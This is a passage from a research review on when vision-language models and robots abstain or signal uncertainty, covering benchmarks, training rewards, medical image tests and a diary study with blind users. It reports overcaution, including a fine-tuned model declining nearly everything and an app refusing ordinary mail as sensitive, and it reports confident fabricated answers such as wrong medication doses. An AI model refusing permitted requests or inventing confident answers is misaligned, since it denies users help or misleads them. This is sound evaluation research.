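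The paper emphasizes that no system exceeded 65% on both accuracy for answerable questions and abstention for unanswerable ones. This is partly because the questions are hard. Claude declined none of the answerable MMMU questions but got only 60.7% of them right, which better abstention can't improve.

### What the verifier adds

COOPERATE and COMPETE are based on the idea that other models can expose gaps in a model's knowledge. In this literature, the verifier system comes closest to testing that idea on images. A "reasoner" answers the question. A "verifier" then receives the image, question and answer, checks for missing evidence, ambiguity and faulty reasoning, and either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know".

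With Claude, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 38.2% as abstention rose, but the published rates imply that wrong answers to the 300 answerable questions also fell, from about 118 to 35. If the reasoner gave much the same answers in both systems, the verifier withheld about 67 right answers and 83 wrong ones. MM-AQA counts all 150 as needless abstentions, whereas by the standard of Feng and colleagues, withholding the 83 wrong answers was correct.

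The system differs from COOPERATE and COMPETE in ways that limit what it can show about them:

- The same model plays both roles, as in the "self" version of COOPERATE, so the test doesn't show whether a model with different gaps would help.
- A single verifier makes the decision, in place of COOPERATE's three reviewers and judge.
- Nobody argues for a different answer, which is the core of COMPETE.
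- The verifier's instructions list missing evidence as a reason to abstain and call a wrong approval worse than abstaining. The plain prompt for a single model says neither.

Claude reached 62.8% in a single run when the prompt asked it to consider missing evidence, so much of the increase from 1.2% to 82.9% could come from the instructions. To test whether the second pass matters, researchers would have to give the reasoner the verifier's checklist.

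A closer visual version of COOPERATE would use reviewers with different vision encoders, which might not share a misreading. For COMPETE, another model could give a different reading of the picture, such as a bag instead of a pouch, and the system would check whether the answer changes.

Letting the verifier ask for up to two revisions before the final decision did not clearly help. With GPT-5, accuracy on answerable MMMU questions rose from 53.6% to 59.1%, but abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 61.7% to 45.8%. With Claude, accuracy rose by one point and abstention fell by five.

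### Uncertainty signals on the same questions

Madhusudhan and colleagues also applied several text signals to Claude's answers, including its stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A rule that withholds every answer below 5 would decline 59% of the unanswerable MMMU questions and about 34% of the answerable ones. On documents, the same rule would decline 77% of the unanswerable questions and about 19% of the answerable ones. It separates unanswerable from answerable questions much better on documents than on MMMU's diagrams and other pictures, although both sets involve visual evidence.

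To test self-consistency, the system drew ten answers to each MMMU question and abstained if none had a majority. It abstained on only 17% of the unanswerable questions. On the other 83%, most of the samples agreed on an answer that the evidence could not support. This fits the prediction that visual errors repeat across samples, but the questions came with answer options, which also make agreement more likely.

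The paper gives self-consistency a score of −0.109 on these questions. Random abstention is supposed to score 0, but by the published formula it would score below −0.1, because the score also penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions. Self-consistency's score implies that it declined about 12% of answerable questions, so it was slightly better than chance.

### Which gaps models notice

Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down abstention by type of change for Claude, using the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

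| Part | Change | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | The question asks for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | The question allows several answers or contradicts itself | 48 | 45.8% |
| MMMU | Blur, darkness or bars obscure the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Cropping or masks remove part of the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Masks or missing pages remove the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |
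| Documents | Numbers or table columns are corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | The question or table no longer supports a conclusion | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | An added note contradicts the document | 85 | 37.6% |

On the MMMU questions, Claude, like most models in *TRAPSBench*, noticed impossible wording far more often than missing visual evidence. On documents, however, missing evidence was the easiest gap to notice. The researchers suggest that models abstain when a gap is obvious, such as a blank page, and try to recover an answer when part of the evidence remains. The low figure for contradictory notes is harder to interpret, because the original evidence is still there and correct, and a model could reasonably trust it over the added note and answer.

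Zhu, Duan and colleagues compared more models and more types of question in *MoHoBench*. On average, the 28 models declined to answer 21.3% of 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images. Abstention was only weakly related to model size. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often, at 55.3%, and the similarly sized QVQ-72B least often, at 7.4%.

The average abstention rate is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions are also subjective or philosophical, such as whether a photograph of elephants evokes the interconnectedness of living beings. Offering an opinion on that isn't the same kind of error as inventing an expiration date. In a smaller test, five models abstained on average on 67% of questions with false premises, 30% of those that needed outside context, 12% of vague ones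 and 4% of subjective ones.

That smaller test also showed that damaging an image can make models *less* likely to abstain. Two kinds of random noise lowered the abstention rate of all five models, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models become overconfident when they can still make out parts of a noisy picture. Another explanation is that noise hides the evidence against a false premise. If a question about a blizzard comes with a picture of dry ground, a model has to see the ground to reject the question.

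### When the picture is misleading

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated rooms to study two conditions. In one, a piece of furniture hid the object that the question was about. In the other, every object was clearly visible, but the image was misleading because the camera had moved closer to one of two similar objects, making it look larger. The question asked about their real sizes.

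Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fell on the intended cases, and recall is the share of those cases on which it abstained. None of the eight models exceeded 55% on both measures, either on hidden objects or on misleading views. Gemini 3 Flash came closest on hidden objects, with a precision of 61.8% and a recall of 51.4%. GPT-5-mini had a similar precision but a recall of only 8.4%. On misleading views, GPT-4o had a precision of 46.8%, almost the same as the 46.6% that random abstention would give.

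The misleading views are a less strict test of abstention, because a model that corrects for distance can sometimes work out the real sizes. But most models didn't work out the sizes either. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 35 pairs of real photographs, with each pair showing the same two objects from two viewpoints. Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself on 23 pairs, each time choosing whichever object looked larger.

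Gemini 3 Flash declined 42.1% of the size questions without an image, but only 6.3% with the misleading image. For questions about hidden objects, adding the image raised abstention from 14.3% to 44.1%. An image can therefore make a model more likely to abstain by showing that evidence is missing, but it can also supply false evidence that stops the model from abstaining.

A model that abstains could also request a better view. GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five views 70.9% of the time when asked directly. When it first had to detect that the current view was misleading, its success rate fell to 22.6%.

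### Training on examples of declining

The simplest way to train abstention is to show a model examples of it. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o and o1 write replies that acknowledged what a picture didn't show. They mixed these replies with an equal amount of ordinary training data, to limit needless refusals, and trained three small models on the result. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce the replies. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of a good reply relative to a bad one. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

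| Training | Declined when unanswerable | Quality of the stated reasons (1–10) | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 7.0 | 50.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.9% | 3.1 | 49.8% |
| DPO | 83.0% | 6.2 | 50.6% |

The supervised model declined almost everything but gave much worse reasons, which suggests that it learned how to phrase a refusal more than how to recognize when a question can't be answered. MoHoBench can't settle this because it has no answerable questions, so a model that always declined would score 100%. The stable MMMU accuracy shows that the model doesn't decline every kind of question, but not whether it now declines ordinary questions about everyday photographs, which resemble the training examples much more than MMMU's college exam questions do.

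Zhang and colleagues tested answerable questions as well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hidden objects, misleading views, or both, and tested it in new simulated rooms.

| Trained on | Hidden objects: right when answerable | Hidden objects: declined when unanswerable | Misleading views: right when answerable | Misleading views: declined when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 41.0% | 59.6% | 42.9% |
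| Hidden objects | 67.2% | 39.3% | 55.3% | 38.5% |
| Misleading views | 54.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| Both | 70.3% | 62.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |

Training on misleading views doubled abstention on those views but cut it from 41.0% to 7.7% when the object was hidden. The model may have learned that only questions about size are unanswerable. Training on both misleading views and hidden objects improved all four figures, so abstention can improve without lowering accuracy. But the test used rooms from the same simulator and questions from the same templates as the training data, and the study didn't test the model trained on both with a third kind of unanswerable question.

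The trained model also learned to abstain on misleading views more than to interpret them correctly. In a separate test on views where apparent and real size conflicted, answers based on apparent size fell from 58.6% to zero after training. Abstention rose from 37.9% to 86.2%, while answers that matched the real sizes rose only from 3.4% to 13.8%.

### Training the decision itself

He and Chen tried to connect the internal signal to the reply. They first trained the model to move its hidden states toward the direction they had found, but this hardly changed its behavior. Their method, Rep2Act, instead makes the model write its decision first, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then its reasoning and its reply.

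One part of the training makes the decision clear-cut. If v_A and v_U are the logits of the two letters, the loss is

L = max(0, γ − s · (v_A − v_U))

where s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is the required lead. Take an unanswerable question with γ = 2. If A has a logit of 3 and U has 2, the model leans the wrong way and the loss is 3. If A has 1 and U has 3, the lead is large enough and the loss is 0. Another part penalizes the model if its reasoning and reply would be just as likely after the opposite letter.

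On the 300 test questions, Rep2Act raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Always answering would score about 50%. However, these questions came from the same source as the training data. On TUBench, a separate set of unanswerable questions about photographs, tables and other images, the smaller model had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 53.3%, which is 1.1 points above GPT-4o, a 2024 model. This is much less impressive than the result on the 300 test questions.

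Even the TUBench result may overstate how well the method works, because models can detect some of the missing information without understanding the question. TUBench makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and He and Chen trained a probe that detected such cases with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. Another probe identified unanswerable questions in MM-UPD with 90% accuracy from the question and its options, without the image. Results on MM-UPD, including those for the steering method Dr. No, may therefore partly reflect models recognizing odd wording or options. Hasanov and colleagues themselves conclude that an abstention prompt improved results on MM-UPD mainly by making models more cautious in general.

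### Rewards between right and wrong

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies instead of supplying example replies, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. To discourage guessing, the score for abstaining has to lie between those for right and wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable r for "I don't know". The incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues implies that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds (1 + r) / 2, which is 50% at r = 0 and 75% at r = 0.5.

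*TIAR* (2026) points out that setting the reward for abstaining to r = 0, as TruthRL does, fixes the threshold at one half, and proposes a reward that depends on the question. The method samples a group of replies and calculates the share of attempted answers that are right. Abstaining scores 1 if none are right, 0 if half are and −1 if all are. The break-even point is still one half, since answering also scores 0 on average there. The change makes training push harder on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

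*Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining −1. The penalty discourages needless refusals, but it also encourages guessing, because even a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than abstaining. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when a question is answerable, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%, or 83% if the model can't explain what is missing.

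These three studies used text. With images, such rewards could correct some errors that sampling misses at test time. Even if the model misreads an image the same way in every sample, each attempt can still be marked wrong during training because the correct answer is known. *TIAR* would then give abstention its highest reward.

Training can reinforce abstention only after the model has abstained at least once. Claude abstained 1.2% of the time under MM-AQA's plain prompt. At that rate, a group of eight replies would include an abstention only about 9% of the time. Developers can get around this by using a prompt that allows abstention or by first training the model on some supervised examples.

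### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A single reward for the final answer can't show whether a model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then reason about the question and rate its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, so a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.60.

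The reward has three parts, which the researchers weight and add:

1. The model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. It loses the squared difference between its overall confidence and that result. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.81, and one with 0.3 costs 0.09.
3. It loses the squared difference between its visual confidence and an estimate of how certain its perception is.

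Nobody labels whether each description is right, so the third part needs a substitute. Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the image patches and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change (D). They also measure the average token entropy of the description with the full image (H). The estimate is

S = log D − log H

Like VAUQ, the score combines entropy with the effect of hiding part of the image. It is high when the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its words. On 1,500 descriptions, it separated those that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct from the rest with an AUROC of 0.746.

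The table gives averages over thirteen benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B. RLCR is an earlier method that trains a single confidence value.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidence values, no visual estimate | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| With the visual estimate | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

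Most of the gain over the untrained model also appears with RLCR, so it comes from reinforcement learning in general. The rest came from training visual confidence on a measure of how the model used the image. Asking for two values made no difference by itself. The last row adds a stronger penalty on uncertain words in the descriptions that led to wrong answers.

Xiao and colleagues then removed the images from a set of mathematics problems. Average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 in the untrained model, from 0.94 to 0.53 with RLCR, and from 0.83 to 0.22 with the full method. This clearly passes the evidence test, but the test was easy because the training already rewards sensitivity to images with most patches hidden, and a missing image is much more obvious than an illegible date.

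Visual confidence is also not a true probability, because the researchers rescale the estimate S within each training batch so that the target values center on about 0.5. A batch of sharp photographs and a batch of blurred ones would therefore get similar targets on average.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, object that a model trained this way still always answers, and that a low confidence score doesn't make harmful advice safe. They directly train models to abstain, using pictures that have one harmless reading and one dangerous one. In one example, a user shows unlabeled capsules and calls them vitamins. The model correctly describes the capsules as unlabeled but declares the scene safe and gives advice.

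Their reward model scores the description and the judgment separately, so it can reward the first and penalize the second. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same examples to score only the final outcome. They then used each reward model to train Qwen 3.5 2B and tested the resulting models on ambiguous pictures from a different source. A reply counted as correct only if the model declined because the picture was ambiguous. A confident refusal on safety grounds counted as wrong, which keeps epistemic abstention separate from safety refusal.

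The original model was correct on 48.7% of the ambiguous pictures, the model trained on outcomes on 48.3%, and the model trained on separate steps on 61.6%. Accuracy on clear pictures was about the same with either kind of training, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything. GPT-5.4 both helped select the ambiguous pictures and judged the replies, so the figures depend partly on which pictures it labels ambiguous. The model trained on separate steps still treated 38% of the ambiguous pictures as clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

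## Tests in medicine, assistive photography and robotics

Most tests of uncertainty signals in medicine, assistive photography and robotics use existing datasets or simulations. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to daily use. It gave 20 blind and low-vision people an AI app for two weeks and recorded how often the app was wrong and how often it declined to answer, but it did not test an uncertainty signal.

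### Eight signals on medical images

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight uncertainty signals on 12 vision-language models, two of which had biomedical training. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, with 210 images of each of eight types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, microscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), dermoscopy (magnified skin) and fundus photography (the back of the eye). They sampled ten answers to each question and shuffled the options up to four times to limit the effect of any preference a model had for one answer letter.

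Three signals use token probabilities: the average over the answer, the lowest in the answer, and the probability of the chosen option alone. Self-consistency and semantic entropy compare the ten answers. Two others convert the answers into vectors and measure how widely the vectors spread. The last computes an entropy from the probabilities of the sampled answers. The study did not include stated confidence, P(True) or estimators that alter the image.

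The table shows seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the published changes, gives accuracy after the researchers replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct".

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability of the chosen option | AUROC, semantic entropy | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.658 | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 0.670 | 0.618 | 17.6% |
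| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.572 | 30.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (biomedical) | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.562 | 11.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 0.632 | 13.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (biomedical) | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 6.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.551 | 1.6% |

The probability of the chosen option needs only one run and was the best signal, or statistically tied with the best, on 11 of the 12 models. But its highest AUROC was 0.720, and on Molmo-7B it was no better than chance. Good ranking also didn't guarantee good calibration. On MedGemma-27B, this signal had a calibration error of 0.531, compared with 0.187 for the average over the whole answer. A clinician shown the option's probability as a percentage would be badly misled about how likely the answer was to be correct.

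### Where accuracy is lowest

Fazla and colleagues then compared image types for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model. The signals worked best on MRI, where the model got 69.3% of the questions right. They worked worst on endoscopy and histopathology, where it got 34.2% and 32.3% right. No signal had an AUROC clearly above 0.60 on those two types, and the calibration error was about 0.40.

A low AUROC is partly unavoidable when accuracy is this low. Each question had two to five options, so guessing would get 20% to 50% right. If most of the right answers on tissue samples are lucky guesses, no signal can separate them from the unlucky ones. That would do little harm if the uncertainty signal were high on every question, because the system would then decline nearly all of them, but the calibration error suggests that it wasn't. If the model was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.40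 at 32% accuracy means its average confidence was about 72%. This figure is rough because the researchers had to rescale some signals to between 0 and 1.

The link between accuracy and signal quality doesn't hold for every model. Across image types, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was close to zero for semantic entropy on MedGemma-4B and negative (−0.495) for option probability on Molmo-7B. Still, on the most accurate model, the difference between MRI and histopathology was larger than the overall difference between the best and worst signals. A hospital would therefore need to test a signal on each type of image it plans to use.

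### When no option is right

When the researchers added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When they replaced the right answer with that option, accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points, and Molmo-7B chose the new option on fewer than 2% of the questions.

Uncertainty rarely rose along with the errors, as it should have. GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell by 12.3 points after the replacement, and its calibration error rose by 11.5 to 13.0 points across all eight signals, so its average confidence can hardly have changed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a partial exception. Its accuracy fell by 15.6 points, but the calibration error of self-consistency rose by only 2.5 points, which suggests that the model's sampled answers disagreed more once the right answer was gone.

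The failure on medical image questions matches a weakness already known from text. Kadavath and colleagues had seen accuracy and calibration fall on text questions when they replaced an option with "none of the above". The images in the medical test stayed the same, so the failure isn't specifically visual.

Uncertainty on the original question was more informative and helped predict which initially right answers would become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the chosen option predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers added the new option and 0.65 when they replaced the right answer. The figures for GPT-4.1-Mini were 0.77 and 0.63. Fazla and colleagues consider the prediction too weak and inconsistent for use on individual cases.

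A developer could skip the prediction for the added option and ask the question again with the option included. But nobody can run the replacement test on a new patient, because it requires knowing the right answer. The 0.65 is therefore the more useful result, although it is weaker.

### What multiple choice leaves out

A doctor reading a scan doesn't get a list of diagnoses that is sure to include the right one. The multiple-choice format also puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, as it did in the tests by Seifi and colleagues. Fazla and colleagues chose it because it makes right and wrong answers easy to identify. They did not have clinicians check that the questions were meaningful and answerable, and they did not test poor image quality separately.

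Free-text answers create another problem because there is more than one way to judge whether they are correct. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the rule for correctness can change a signal's score, even if the answers and the signal stay the same. Suppose the reference answer is "pneumonia" and the model confidently writes "infection in the left lung". A strict rule counts this as a confident error and a lenient one counts it as a confident success, which can change the AUROC.

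### Everyday pictures, heart traces and galaxies

A simple prompt can work better than these results suggest, at least on familiar images. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) asked six models to sort images into ten everyday categories, such as dogs and automobiles. They also told the models to reply "unknown" if they found an image ambiguous. As the researchers added noise to the images, the models declined more of them, and accuracy on the rest was much higher than without this instruction.

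The models could also reject pictures that belonged to none of the categories. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of 1,200 such pictures and only about 2% (calculated from the published scores) of the 1,800 that did belong.

The same approach was less reliable on electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. The models had to label 1,000 real traces as normal or abnormal and reject 500 random line drawings. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but its precision of 0.36 implies that it also rejected about 89% of the real traces. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection, but the prompt also allowed "unknown" for traces the model couldn't classify, so a model that can't read heart traces may have been right to decline. Qwen2-VL-7B almost always told traces from drawings, but that result doesn't show whether it correctly classified the traces as normal or abnormal.

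The opposite failure occurred when models had to sort 5,000 galaxy images into four shapes. Volunteers had classified the images earlier, and their disagreement shows which ones are ambiguous. The models' accuracy fell as disagreement rose, but letting them answer "unknown" barely helped.

To find out why, the researchers had the models write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed. For everyday pictures, the captions varied more as noise increased, and they also varied more for images the models went on to reject. For galaxies, they varied by the same amount whether or not the volunteers agreed. Confidence computed from repeated answers didn't change with the ambiguity either. The researchers attribute this to the models lacking the expertise to see that a galaxy is ambiguous, just as a person who has never learned to look for faint spiral arms wouldn't wonder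 whether a picture shows them.

They conclude that models trained for a particular field are essential for reliable uncertainty. The clinical study gives little support for this so far, because the two biomedical models were the worst calibrated of the 12. But those models were also no more accurate than the general ones, so the study can't show how real expertise would affect the signals.

### Photographs taken by blind people

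Questions that a photograph can't answer, such as one about blurred packaging, need a different test from questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer, such as one about an unfamiliar galaxy. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) labels the two kinds differently. On VizWiz, the collection of questions from blind people, a model should abstain if the photograph lacks the information, so the label is the same for every model. On a set of food photographs, a model should abstain only if it can't recognize the dish, meaning it doesn't rank the right name first and also fails in ten separate attempts.

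*VizWiz Grand Challenge* attributes many of the unanswerable questions in VizWiz to low image quality, and also mentions fingers in front of the camera. A detector for questions irrelevant to the picture did poorly on these unanswerable questions because they were often relevant.

*Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of uncertainty signals on two sets of questions that include unanswerable ones. Answer probabilities were better calibrated in models that take images than in comparable text-only models, where sampling methods generally did better. Xuan and colleagues later found that most models' stated confidence was less well calibrated on images, so the effect of adding images may depend on the signal. Eisenschlos and colleagues found no clearly best method and proposed a score that combines sampling with answer probabilities.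 More recently, semantic entropy separated poor VizWiz photographs from clean ones fairly well in VLM-UQBench.

He and Chen object that models tested on benchmarks such as VizWiz are asked to identify unanswerable questions, so the benchmarks measure whether a model can do this when asked, not whether it declines unprompted. The diary study comes closer to measuring unprompted refusals. Its app ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o with no instructions about when to abstain. The app described each photograph in a sentence, and participants could then ask questions.

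The participants asked 549 questions that the photographs could answer. The app answered 311 correctly and 35 partly, gave some false information on 122 (22.2%), and declined 59 (10.8%). It failed to respond to the other 22 or ignored them. The app gave false information on 54 of the 156 requests to read text or graphics. Some of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong medication dose or cooking time. The app told one participant that a cheese had no mold, and a friend then found some.

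When the app declined to read text, it was mostly because the content seemed sensitive, not because the text was unreadable. It was also inconsistent, reading out one participant's letter about salary payments but refusing to read similar mail for another. When text was unreadable, it made up a confident-sounding answer instead of declining. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that the participants were experienced users who had been warned not to base critical decisions on the app. The participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

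Users may also blame themselves for a model's mistakes. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often attributed errors to their own camera alignment or lighting. A warning about a poor photograph would help them only if it appeared when the photograph had caused the error.

### Showing users where descriptions disagree

A system can also pass its uncertainty on to the user instead of abstaining. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports a controlled study with 15 blind participants. Three models described each of nine difficult images three times. Participants saw one description, a list of all nine descriptions of the image, or a combined version that showed where the models agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims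 they considered unreliable.

| Participants saw | Claims flagged per image | False or unverifiable claims flagged, total | Mistaken flags, total | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The combined version increased the number of flagged claims 4.9 times. Mistaken flags rose less steeply than correct ones, so general suspicion doesn't fully explain the increase. But 94% of the flags on the combined version were based on inconsistency, so participants would probably have missed an error that all three models shared. The researchers also chose images likely to produce disagreement, so the study doesn't show whether the same display would reduce trust in accurate descriptions of clear pictures.

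### Robots that ask for help

A robot can ask a person what to do instead of risking damage by acting on a wrong guess. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. A language model scores several possible actions, and KnowNo keeps those whose scores pass a threshold set on calibration tasks. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

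Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.40 and everything else 0.05. Two actions are above the threshold of 0.15, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities had been 0.93 and 0.04, the robot would have acted without asking.

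Like other conformal methods, KnowNo requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. Its signal comes from a language model, so it is best suited to ambiguous instructions. If the robot's vision system mistook the metal bowl for a plastic one, the language model could choose the wrong bowl without signaling uncertainty.

### Abstention in robot planners

For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 50 people wrote 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces, and 32.4% of the questions lacked information needed for an answer. The researchers then built AbstainEQA, a benchmark with 1,636 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people declined 91.2%. The model declined 86.3% of the questions that asked for unavailable information, such as who put a vase on a table,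 but only 4.4% of those with an unclear reference, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with several white cabinets.

A prompt about abstaining mostly made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more cautious in general. The model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the precision of its abstentions fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. This implies that the share of answerable questions it declined rose from about 9% to 58%.

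Fine-tuning gave a recall of 83.3% and a precision of 89.1%, but a version trained only on text did about as well, and so did BERT, a small language model that never saw the videos. A model can infer many of the labels from the wording of the questions, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that it has checked the scene.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested instructions instead of questions. Their benchmark pairs still images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining 39.0%, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, declined 16.5%. The six models tested declined 41.3% of instructions about missing objects but only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects.

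On a sample of 1,000 instructions, a prompt with a rule about abstaining and some examples raised Gemini Robotics' abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. The benchmark has no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a robot that never moved would score 100%. The results for AbstainEQA show how much unnecessary abstention such a benchmark can miss. Yeke and colleagues also count it as an error if a robot looks for an object that isn't in view, although searching would often be sensible.

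### Signals while a robot is moving

Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into movements. Some produce these movements as tokens, so researchers can use the token probabilities as an uncertainty signal. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small classifier on the probabilities at each step to predict whether the robot needs help.

Averaging such a signal over a whole task can hide a brief spike just before a failure, much as averaging over an answer dilutes one uncertain token, so a failed run can appear less uncertain than a successful one. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) instead uses the highest value within a moving window and gives more weight to rapid back-and-forth movements. This method predicted failures substantially better on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

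Other detectors use the model's internal states. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes SAFE, an earlier detector whose predictions of failure carried over to new tasks. The paper's own method probes the vision-language part of the model to distinguish unfamiliar scenes, ambiguous instructions, and mismatches between scene and instruction. The robot then acts, reasons further or abstains, and it reasons further only when a case is partly unfamiliar. Yeke and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain, and Wu and colleagues found the same for most of the larger models they tested. Further reasoning could therefore produce a confident plan for a task the robot should have declined.
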